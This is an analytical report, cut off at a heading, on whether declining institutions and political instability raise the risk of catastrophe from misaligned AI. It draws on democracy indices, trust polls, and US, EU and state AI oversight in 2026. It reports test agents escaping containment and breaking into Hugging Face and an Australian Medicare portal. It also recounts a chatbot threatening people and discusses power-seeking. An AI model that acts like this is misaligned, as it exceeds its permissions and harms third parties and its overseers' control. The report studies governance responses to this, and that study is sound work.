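# Do Institutional Decline and Political Instability Raise the Risk of Catastrophic Misaligned AI?

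## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Many researchers worry that a capable enough one could cause a catastrophe, which here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Most work on preventing this is technical, and studies how to train AI systems to pursue the intended goals and how to tell whether the training succeeded. A smaller body of writing argues that weakened government, lost public trust and political violence make a catastrophe more likely, because they lead officials to supervise AI companies badly, companies and states to race one another harder, and societies to respond poorly to warnings. Critics answer that these links are speculative. Some suspect that AI is damaging politics, rather than that political decline is making AI more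 dangerous. Others suspect that turmoil might slow AI development and leave more time to prevent a catastrophe.

Proponents have seldom set the claim out in full, and it is hard to test until somebody does.

### From a misaligned system to a catastrophe

Developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals down as instructions, so its aims are a by-product of training. The system may have all the information it needs about what people want and still aim at something else. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observed that language models are trained on so much human writing that the difficulty is now making them care about ethics, rather than giving them enough information about it.

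Such a system becomes dangerous when it can act on its aims. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them whatever its goal is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, note that researchers such as Paul Christiano and Joseph Carlsmith study this "power-seeking" without assuming any specific level of intelligence.

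For a catastrophe to happen, three things have to go wrong. Someone has to build a dangerous system. Everyone in a position to catch the danger has to miss it or fail to act on it. And once the system is running, people have to fail to contain it, because they cannot switch it off or cannot limit the damage in time.

A small, harmless case shows the sequence. In 2023 Microsoft, hoping to take search traffic from Google, released what Ord calls "a powerful, but badly misaligned system". It threatened revenge on a journalist and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thinks the system was simulating a vengeful persona and not really seeking revenge. It was also not really an agent, meaning a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Microsoft then reduced the behaviour. The system was built misaligned, and nobody caught the problem or acted on it before release, but containment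 worked. An event like this, which shows a dangerous behaviour before it causes a catastrophe, is called a warning incident or, more commonly, a "warning shot".

The chance of a catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(not caught, if built) × P(not contained, if built and not caught)

Because the terms multiply, small changes compound. For illustration, if weaker institutions raised each of the three terms by a tenth, the overall risk would rise by about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). If they raised one term by a tenth and lowered another by a tenth, the risk would hardly change (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). Showing that weaker institutions make one step worse is therefore not enough to show that they raise the overall risk.

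### What "decline" covers

Institutional decline is a lasting weakening of public bodies' ability to do their work, of people's trust in those bodies, or of the checks on those who hold power. Political instability means irregular or contested transfers of power, political violence, and abrupt reversals of policy. These parts can change independently, and some may raise the risk while others lower it, so it is a mistake to treat them as one thing, as writers on AI risk often do.

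State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whatever they are. For AI, it depends on things like whether an agency employs engineers who can examine a model and whether companies obey the agency's orders. Capacity can decline even in a politically stable country. Ord recalls that he held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control in very high regard before Covid, and that they did not live up to it. He had heard one hypothesis that both once had the necessary skills but lost them over decades of not being tested.

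Checks on power are the courts, legislatures, elections and newspapers that limit what rulers may do. A government can remove them and keep its capacity, or even increase it, so a state can be both stable and unaccountable. The forum writer Yelnats T.J. (2024) argues in *Destabilization of the United States* that authoritarian rule reliably brings economic decline and violence, but concedes in a footnote that China, Singapore and Rwanda are counterexamples. An unchecked but capable government could halt a dangerous AI project by decree, but it could also order one, with nobody in a position to object.

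Institutional trust is the public's belief that official bodies are competent and act in good faith. That belief can be mistaken, since people can distrust a good regulator or trust an ineffective one. Trust matters for AI mostly because it affects whether people believe official warnings and go along with the measures that follow.

Political violence can break out in a state that remains strong. Yelnats T.J. discusses the political scientist Barbara Walter, who warns of civil war in the United States partly because "anocracy", a regime between democracy and autocracy, has predicted civil conflict elsewhere. Walter concedes that experts are unsure why and that they take anocracy to be a proxy for weak government. Yelnats T.J. adds that the United States does not have a weak government.

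An ordinary election can also reverse policy, without violence or irregularity. Ord recounts that Donald Trump intended to let New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, lapse, but the incoming Biden administration re-signed it at the last minute. A company that expects the next government to scrap a safety rule has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

### A risk factor and a direct cause

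The claim treats institutional decline as a risk factor for catastrophe, not as the direct cause of deaths. Ord sharpened the concept of a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020). As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen restate his definition, a risk factor is a situation, state of affairs or event that may not itself be an existential risk, but that can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce people's ability to respond to one. Its opposite, which lowers the probability, is called a security factor in *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on an effective altruism forum. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This report uses a less strict standard, under which mass death counts even if humanity recovers, but the idea of a risk factor applies unchanged.

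An asteroid is a direct cause of catastrophe because it does the damage itself. A war between great powers might be a risk factor, since humanity could survive the war but be left with new weapons that it could not survive. If the claim is right, a regulator with too few staff to inspect a misaligned AI system is also a risk factor, and the system is the direct cause.

In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explains how to measure a factor's contribution to risk. He imagines a button that would guarantee that no great powers go to war but leave the world otherwise unchanged, and asks how far pressing it would lower the total risk over the century. He guessed by about a tenth. Stated as the same kind of counterfactual, the present claim is that the same AI technology would carry less risk if institutions were sounder.

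The claim requires only that a catastrophe from misaligned AI be more likely in a world with declining institutions and unstable politics than in an otherwise similar world without them. It could hold even if misalignment has purely technical causes and good government would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

The phrase "the same AI technology" holds fixed what developers can build, so the claim leaves out any effect of politics on the pace of invention. Suppose turmoil delays the most capable systems by ten years and researchers use the time well. Each system would meet weaker safeguards when it arrived, as the claim predicts, yet the total risk might have fallen. Anyone deciding whether to worry about decline needs to know the total risk, which includes the effect of the delay.

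Risk factors also overlap. Restoring public trust would change how much restoring state capacity could still reduce the risk, and Ord points out that the contributions of different factors need not add up to one. Separate estimates for trust, capacity and political violence therefore cannot simply be added together.

Ord warned that people may use the concept to relabel work they already wanted to do, since almost everything people already think important, such as better education, bears on humanity's survival somehow. Institutional decline is an obvious candidate for such relabeling, because most people who worry about it did so before they gave any thought to AI.

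### Where the claim comes from

The general idea is older than its application to AI. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, argued that researchers should also look for slower, more indirect paths to catastrophe, which may be just as deadly as explosive events that could kill everyone at once, and more likely. In the 2020 interview, Ord made a similar argument about climate change. He suggested that it puts stress on governments and international institutions, and that this stress might raise the largest risks, including AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth or so, though he said he was only sketching combinations of numbers. By 2024 he counted racing as a bad development in AI risk and improved governance as a good one, and he feared that competition between the largest technology companies would make it harder for AI laboratories to "pull the emergency brake".

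Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen start with AI as a cause of political trouble, but the claim needs some of the later steps in their argument. They argue that a growing sense of an arms race between states may inhibit international coordination and discourage safety precautions. They also describe how hard states find it to regulate very large companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service before the parties reached an agreement. This example fits poorly with an explanation based on institutional decline, because nothing in it suggests that the Australian state had decayed. The companies had grown, and a government can lose control of an industry that way without becoming less competent.

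*Destabilization of the United States* states the claim most directly of these early works. Yelnats T.J. drafted it in 2022 for a competition run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and published an extended version in July 2024, the day after an attempt to assassinate Trump. Most of the essay argues that polarisation is driving the country towards either authoritarian rule or civil conflict. The section on AI consists of two sentences and a footnote. In it, Yelnats T.J. argues that an authoritarian would have an incentive to develop AI recklessly to suppress the population, and could well be less likely to listen to experts who warn about safety and more inclined to compete with other great powers over the technology. The footnote adds that a right-wing authoritarian would care less about biased training data. A separate passage on great-power conflict says that cooperation on AI safety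 would "evaporate".

None of these arguments includes an estimate of how much destabilisation would add to the danger from AI. Yelnats T.J., who regards climate change as the more significant part of the problem, puts the chance of destabilisation itself at 60 per cent over ten years and considers 15 per cent the lowest reasonable estimate.

The reasoning also has gaps. The two sentences don't mention that a ruler who wants AI for policing needs it to obey, which is a motive to take alignment seriously. They also cover only authoritarian rule. For civil conflict, the essay offers a scenario its author calls highly speculative, in which fighters cut the San Francisco Bay Area's supply lines. This would disrupt the safety researchers who work there, but also the companies building the systems, so it could raise or lower the risk. One reader commented on the essay that in an all-out AI arms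 race it would make little difference whether the United States was democratic or authoritarian, because division between nations mattered far more. These gaps don't refute the claim, but they do mean that its best-known early version is a sketch and that most of the support has to come from elsewhere.

### Five tests

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true together.

1. The decline is real. At least one of the parts described above has worsened, and lastingly, in the countries where frontier developers work. (A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI systems of its time.)

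2. The decline changes at least one of the three steps. It makes people more likely to build a dangerous system, less likely to catch it, or less able to contain it. A general sense that government has got worse will not do. There has to be a mechanism, such as an inspection that nobody carries out or a safety test that a company skips to beat a rival.

3. Nothing offsets the change. The forum writer poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, met this difficulty with tension between states. Tension raises the risk to the extent that it hampers cooperation and cooperation lowers risk. But it may also speed up defensive technology, and it may lead countries to adopt different policies, so that they do not all make the same mistake. The author could not tell which effect was larger and left tension out of the numerical model altogether.

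4. Neither reverse causation nor a confounder explains the link. AI may be weakening institutions, or some third factor may be moving both. The rapid growth of a few technology companies, for example, could loosen governments' hold on industry and hasten the building of dangerous systems at the same time. Reverse causation would not settle the matter by itself, since institutions that AI had damaged might still be worse at controlling AI. It would mean that the two getting worse together is no evidence that decline adds to the danger.

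5. The effect is large enough to matter.

A chain of conditions like this is less likely to hold than it seems. A reader who was 80 per cent sure of each condition, and took them to be independent, should be only about 33 per cent sure that all of them hold. Robert Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, wondered whether people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong because the added detail makes a story vivid, even though it also makes the story less likely. Ord allowed that this could be right, but thought it risky to win arguments by attributing a bias to the other side. In the claim's favour, the second condition can come true in any of three ways.

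Ord expected arguments of this type to fail because the added risk would be too small. If two independent disasters each have a one in a hundred chance of happening, and the harm comes only when they coincide, the chance of that harm is one in ten thousand. Institutional decline could still add substantial risk in two ways. It may already be under way, in which case its probability is not small. It may also affect a risk that is already large, so that even a slight proportional increase is large in absolute terms.

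## Have institutions declined, and how can anyone tell?

The claim depends on a real and lasting institutional decline in the countries where frontier developers work. Most of them work in the United States, so the American figures matter most. These figures come from expert ratings, opinion polls and records of events.

### Expert ratings of democracy

The largest set of ratings comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks experts on each country to score many features of that country's politics, such as how hard the government tries to censor the press and whether officials apply rules impartially. Typically five or more experts score each feature independently, and V-Dem combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections and the limits that courts, the legislature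 and the law place on the executive.

At the end of 2025 V-Dem put the United States at 0.57 on this index, down from 0.75 a year earlier. This was the largest one-year fall in American records, which go back to 1789, and no other country's fall that year was more than about a third as large. Of the 25,464 country-years in the data, only 36 had a bigger one-year drop. The biggest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940. The exact American score for 2025 is uncertain, with a 68 per cent range of 0.51 to 0.62, but even the top of that range is well below the 2024 estimate.

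*Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), separates the decline into parts. The score for Congress's limits on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts' limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Experts' rating of how well bodies other than the legislature oversee the executive, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. The rating for whether Congress investigates misconduct in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Among the events behind these numbers, Nord and colleagues list Trump's dismissal of the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies and the departure during the year of, by some estimates, more than 300,000 federal employees.

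Experts score most of the index's election features only in election years, so the 2025 figure carries forward their judgement of the 2024 vote. This limited how far the United States' score could fall, and the midterm elections of November 2026 could raise or lower it.

A single year also cannot show that a decline will last. The American score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, but by 2023 it had recovered about half of that loss, reaching 0.79. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70 per cent of the recent episodes in which they became less democratic, often around the first election after the decline began.

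Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, added a commentary to the same report in which they call some of its conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance". They object to averages weighted by population, because a few large countries can drive a "global" trend. They also object to sorting countries into types such as "liberal" and "electoral" democracy, because the cutoffs on a continuous scale are arbitrary. With each country counted once, the world average on the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. But the four accept the American drop, which they call "the big story" and attribute mostly to weaker media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the executive to account.

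The other places that matter for AI look different. The United Kingdom scored 0.69 in 2025, and Nord and colleagues newly list it among the countries becoming less democratic. To be listed, a country must fall by at least 0.1 on a narrower index of elections and political freedoms, though they consider the start and end dates of such episodes arbitrary in many respects. Within the European Union, Denmark scored 0.88, France 0.80, Germany 0.78 and Hungary 0.32, and seven member states are on the list. V-Dem rates countries, so none of these scores describes the EU's own institutions.

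China scored 0.04, which leaves so little room to fall that the index could hardly register a decline there. The index also isn't designed to measure whether the Chinese government can carry out its decisions.

### Trust in government

The longest American series on trust began in 1958, when the National Election Study first asked people how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, extends the series to September 2025, when 17 per cent of Americans answered "just about always" or "most of the time". The figure was 22 per cent in May 2024 and 73 per cent in 1958.

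Most of that fall had happened by 1980, when Vietnam, Watergate and a bad economy had reduced the share of Americans who trusted the government to about a quarter. Trust recovered in the mid-1980s and again in the late 1990s, and it reached 60 per cent in one poll a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Iraq War and the financial crisis then pushed it down again, and it stood at 17 per cent in 2019 and 16 per cent in 2023. The polls therefore show that trust was already very low when the age of powerful AI began, and they give little evidence that it has collapsed since.

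The total also obscures opposite changes in the two parties. From May 2024 to September 2025, trust among Democrats fell from 35 to 9 per cent, the lowest Bell records for them, while trust among Republicans rose from 11 to 26 per cent. Since the 1970s, supporters of the president's party have been more trusting than supporters of the other party. The question therefore seems to measure largely whether people like the current president, which tells us little about the institutions themselves.

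Pew's series also calls for some caution because it joins polls from six sources and smooths most of them with a three-poll average. In October 2011 Pew's own poll gave 20 per cent, and a CBS and *New York Times* poll about two weeks later gave 10. The fall from 22 to 17 per cent does at least come from one organisation asking the same question. But the question names no agency, and the answers don't distinguish people who think officials are dishonest from people who think they are incompetent.

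By contrast, another survey, the Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025), found that trust rose over the year, most of all among Republicans under 50. Even so, only one in three Americans trusted the government (Silva, 2025, *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds*). Some of the change may not be a gain in trust. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025) reported that the share of independents who said they distrusted the federal government fell from 67 to 48 per cent, but the share who answered "don't know" or could not answer rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

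The Partnership for Public Service also asked Americans about civil servants. Forty-nine per cent said they trusted them and 23 per cent said they did not. Some people who distrust "Washington" evidently don't distrust the officials who work there.

### Have the experts become gloomier?

Expert ratings can fall because politics has got worse or because experts judge it more harshly. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) tried to separate the two by looking at indicators that require little judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections. If rulers everywhere were tilting elections in their own favour, they should be losing less often. Little and Meng found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

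Little and Meng considered two reasons why the expert ratings might have fallen anyway, both restated in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, one of several responses to their article. Rulers may have turned to subtler methods that simple counts miss, or heavy press coverage of democratic decline may have led experts to mark countries down for conduct they would once have let pass. Little and Meng thought both could be true and leaned towards the second. They conceded that they could not rule out major backsliding that only human judgement can detect, but held that existing evidence did not justify asserting it.

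V-Dem researchers replied that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. Suppose a government starts harassing reporters and ignoring auditors but still counts every vote honestly. The country would become less democratic on a liberal definition, but its election results would not reflect the change. The researchers also challenged the assumption that countable indicators are a gold standard for checking experts, and questioned whether there was compelling evidence that experts had raised their standards.

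Little and Meng had suggested that a media echo chamber might influence expert coders, many of whom are based in the United States. Gorokhovskaia (2024) replied for Freedom House, which publishes its own yearly ratings, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, and disputed that this explained the gap between Freedom House's trend and Little and Meng's.

Another paper in the exchange, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to estimate the scores that judgement-based indices would give. It found no change or, at most, a modest decline in the world's average level of democracy, which is closer to Little and Meng's result than to the alarming accounts. Freedom House's ratings matched the observable record especially poorly. More recently, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow took up the dispute in *Objectivity of Measurement in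 Political Science* (2025), which distinguishes three aspects of objectivity. The distinction is a useful warning against treating "objective" as a synonym for "accurate", because a count can be free of anyone's opinion and still not measure what it was supposed to.

Little and Meng wrote about the world average, and before 2025, so their doubt applies only partly to the recent American figures. General pessimism among experts should lower many countries' ratings a little each year. It would not easily lower one country's rating by 0.18 while nearly all the others stayed the same. But experts on American politics alone could have become more pessimistic. Nord and colleagues note that 61 per cent of V-Dem's experts were born or live in the main country they rate, which protects the ratings of Ghana or Japan from the influence of American news but probably exposes the American ratings to it.

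Facts on the public record point in the same direction. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, and Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Trump also dismissed inspectors general. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that checks on the American executive weakened in 2025, but whether they weakened as much as the 0.18 change in the index suggests is a matter of judgement.

### Political violence and the 4 per cent figure

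Political violence is harder to track with these tools. V-Dem rates freedom from political killings, and the American rating fell significantly, but that indicator covers killings by the state and its agents, not shootings of politicians by private citizens.

Nord and colleagues describe several incidents of intimidation and violence. In 2025, judges who had ruled against Trump received hoax pizza deliveries in the name of another judge's son, whom a gunman posing as a delivery driver had killed in 2020. Immigration officers shot two people dead in Minnesota in early 2026. Election officials have faced harassment, and 40 per cent of them have left their posts since the 2020 election. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends using records of events like these to see how erosion works in practice, but warns that they are hard to add up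 for comparisons between countries. They also lack a baseline, so they show that intimidation happens in American public life but not that it has become more common. The evidence for a rise in political violence is therefore weaker here than the evidence that checks have weakened.

*Destabilization of the United States* reports Barbara Walter's argument that the United States belongs to a class of countries with a 4 per cent yearly risk of civil conflict. Walter relies on the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the CIA set up to study past conflicts. In the group's model, the warning signs were anocracy and the mobilisation of people along ethnic lines, and countries with both had the 4 per cent risk. If that rate applied to the United States and stayed constant, the chance of conflict over ten years would be about a third (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

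It applies only if the United States counts as an anocracy. Walter took that classification from one index, the Center for Systemic Peace's Polity scale, which had moved the country just below its cutoff for a democracy. Yelnats T.J. points out that other ratings still counted the country as a democracy, and is unsure how valid the argument is.

Events since then have not settled the matter. The Garden of Forking Paths' *Is American democracy doomed?*, a newsletter essay by a political scientist, reports that Polity reclassified the United States as a non-democracy in early 2025, "at the cusp of autocracy". Polity wrote that the country was "no longer" a democracy, which implies that it had restored that status in the meantime. On Walter's reasoning, the 4 per cent risk would have applied, lapsed and applied again within a few years. V-Dem, by contrast, still classes the United States as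 an electoral democracy after the fall of 2025, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes.

The V-Dem investigators' complaint about arbitrary lines applies especially here. A country that slips just under a cut-off has barely changed, yet the method assigns it the average record of a whole class, whose members may have had little else in common with the United States. And if anocracy is only a proxy for weak government, a country with a strong government should face a lower risk than the class average. The 4 per cent is better read as the historical frequency for a group the United States may not belong to than as a forecast.

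### Which of these measures bear on AI

Much of what a democracy index measures, such as who may vote and how easily parties can form, has little bearing on whether anyone would catch a dangerous AI system before its release.

The ratings for legislative investigation and for oversight by other public bodies are more relevant, and the United States fell furthest on these. But they measure oversight of the executive, and a president whom Congress no longer restrains could still regulate AI firms strictly. The more direct danger is that a government agency could deploy an unsafe AI system itself and no inspector general or committee would ask about it. V-Dem's ratings of impartial administration and predictable enforcement, which also declined, are closer to what a company would experience. A firm has less reason to follow rules if it expects officials to enforce them based on favouritism.

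The figure for trust in civil servants is probably a better guide to how people would receive an official warning than the figure for trust in Washington as a whole. The departure of 300,000 federal employees is the closest measure of state capacity here, but it doesn't show how many of them understood machine learning or what work stopped when they left. The United Kingdom scores 0.12 higher than the United States, but the scores don't measure whether a regulator in either country can hire an engineer whom a frontier developer also wants.

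## Do weaker institutions mean worse oversight of AI developers?

Oversight means checking a frontier developer from outside, through inspections, reporting duties, audits and penalties. It matters mostly at the second step towards a catastrophe, where people have to catch a dangerous system before it does harm. To do that, a public body needs information about what the developer is doing, staff who can judge it, the authority to act, and penalties that cost the company more than compliance would. The company also has to believe that the rule will outlast the next election, or it may wait for its repeal instead of complying.

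### Learning what a developer is doing

The company that trained an unreleased model holds almost all the important information about it. Officials can get that information from company reports, inspections, employees who come forward, or executives questioned under oath by a legislature. Institutional decline can cut off all of these sources. A government can scrap the reporting requirement or lose the staff who read the reports. Experts judge that Congress now seldom investigates the executive branch, and a legislature like that may not investigate companies either. Wiblin, the podcast host who interviewed Ord, lists questions he wants Congress to ask developers, including which models they are training now and how much computing power they are using.

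President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. But the order dealt with how models performed in tests, not with models escaping their test environments, which caused the trouble in 2026.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI later said it had worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Until then OpenAI had nothing to report, so no reporting rule could have made it disclose this sooner.

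Hugging Face did know sooner. From January 2027, members of the public, including victims, will be able to report suspected incidents to New York State, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Such a report would have alerted officials a few days earlier at most. Officials could have learned of the break-in while it was happening only if somebody had been watching the test, either an inspector with access to the agents' logs or company staff with a legal duty to monitor them. OpenAI had earlier opposed California's law but has since asked the state to extend it to require such monitoring during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

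That law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out what counts as a critical incident, including a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the files that hold what it has learned), and a model that deceives its own developer to get round safety controls. A break-in to another company's servers that hurts nobody can fall outside all of these. California had a working agency and a law in force, but the law's wording left a gap.

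In the other incident, OpenAI's agents gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. A stronger public body could have shortened this delay more than the one in July. If the law counted the event as an incident, a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, like New York's, would have led OpenAI to report it at least a week earlier, and perhaps several weeks earlier. A reporting deadline could not have helped between June and August, when OpenAI did not know about the intrusion. But the government's own security staff could have noticed it themselves, because the portal belonged to a public scheme. The case is a reason to value state capacity, though it doesn't suggest that Australia's had declined.

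The European Union's experience shows that requiring developers to report incidents does not guarantee regulators a full view of them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the act on makers of general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

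Institutional decline therefore probably made little difference to this first requirement in 2026. A public body that depends on company reports can't know more than the company does, however healthy the institutions around it are. New York's deadline has the same limit, because it starts running only when a company determines that an incident has occurred or knows facts that give it good reason to believe so. A company that monitors its agents badly will be slow to find out.

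### Expertise to judge it

Officials who receive a report still have to understand it. In the United States, that job belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, many of them before release. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and by October 2026 had renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

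Decline would damage such a body by driving out specialists, choosing leaders for loyalty over knowledge, or hiding its work from people who could correct it. Some recent events at CAISI fit this description. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has been CAISI's acting director. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*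 (2026).

CAISI's budget is evidence against decline. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, both of which began under Biden. The United States has never had a well-funded testing body. The Associated Press puts the budget of the British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer, which also counts a government loan to CAISI, puts it at almost six times and reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff.

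CAISI has also kept some good people. Transformer reports that many consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington, and that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. Yet the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This may mean that CAISI finds fewer vulnerabilities, though it may also have passed on findings that the companies did not publish.

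Lower government pay makes all of this harder. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, but his bill to establish CAISI in law provides $20 million. Competition for people also affects those who advise the states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should carry out SB 53. One person who worked on it has since joined the state agency that receives incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

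Money would not solve the whole problem, because nobody yet knows how to test agents well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test even an agent that books flights. Older methods checked whether the flight had been booked correctly. An agent can pass that check and still make a serious mistake, which a tester will miss unless they look at every step the agent took.

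### Authority to act

CAISI can test models, but companies submit them voluntarily. It cannot order a company to do anything, and no federal agency or developer has a legal duty to listen to it.

The US government can stop a frontier model quickly. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. CAISI seems to have tested them days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among people with access to the president, including cabinet members, business leaders and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. In its account, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. The government had no settled procedure for basing the decision on evidence, so it could as easily stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one alone.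 This resembles the pattern in the democracy ratings, where checks on the president weakened most.

CAISI's independence has weakened too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI the influence and money it lacked in June, which could happen even if the critics are right.

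The administration's main answer to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. On paper, it covers more than SB 53, since the companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems. But the accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text provides for no common testing method and no government appointee, so each company picks its own auditor.

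At a meeting on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether the signatories meet those deadlines, but in November the administration had not yet explained how it would monitor compliance.

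The AI Office, by contrast, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

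Some lawyers dispute how far this authority reaches. They argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the models that broke out were still in testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If courts accept that reading, the EU can act after an escape but has no authority over the tests that make one possible.

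American states have passed laws of their own. The table shows where each set of rules stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Reduce risks, use outside testers for very capable models, report serious incidents |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |
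| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027; registration already open | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits of compliance |

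These laws leave most technical decisions to the companies. Ziosi and her co-authors defend this approach, which they trace to the principle of "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this principle, developers design the safeguards because they know the most about their models, and the state checks their claims. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

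Illinois's audits address part of this objection, as does New York's new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed instead that private bodies designated by the attorney general certify models and that developers gain some protection from lawsuits in return.

### A penalty that bites

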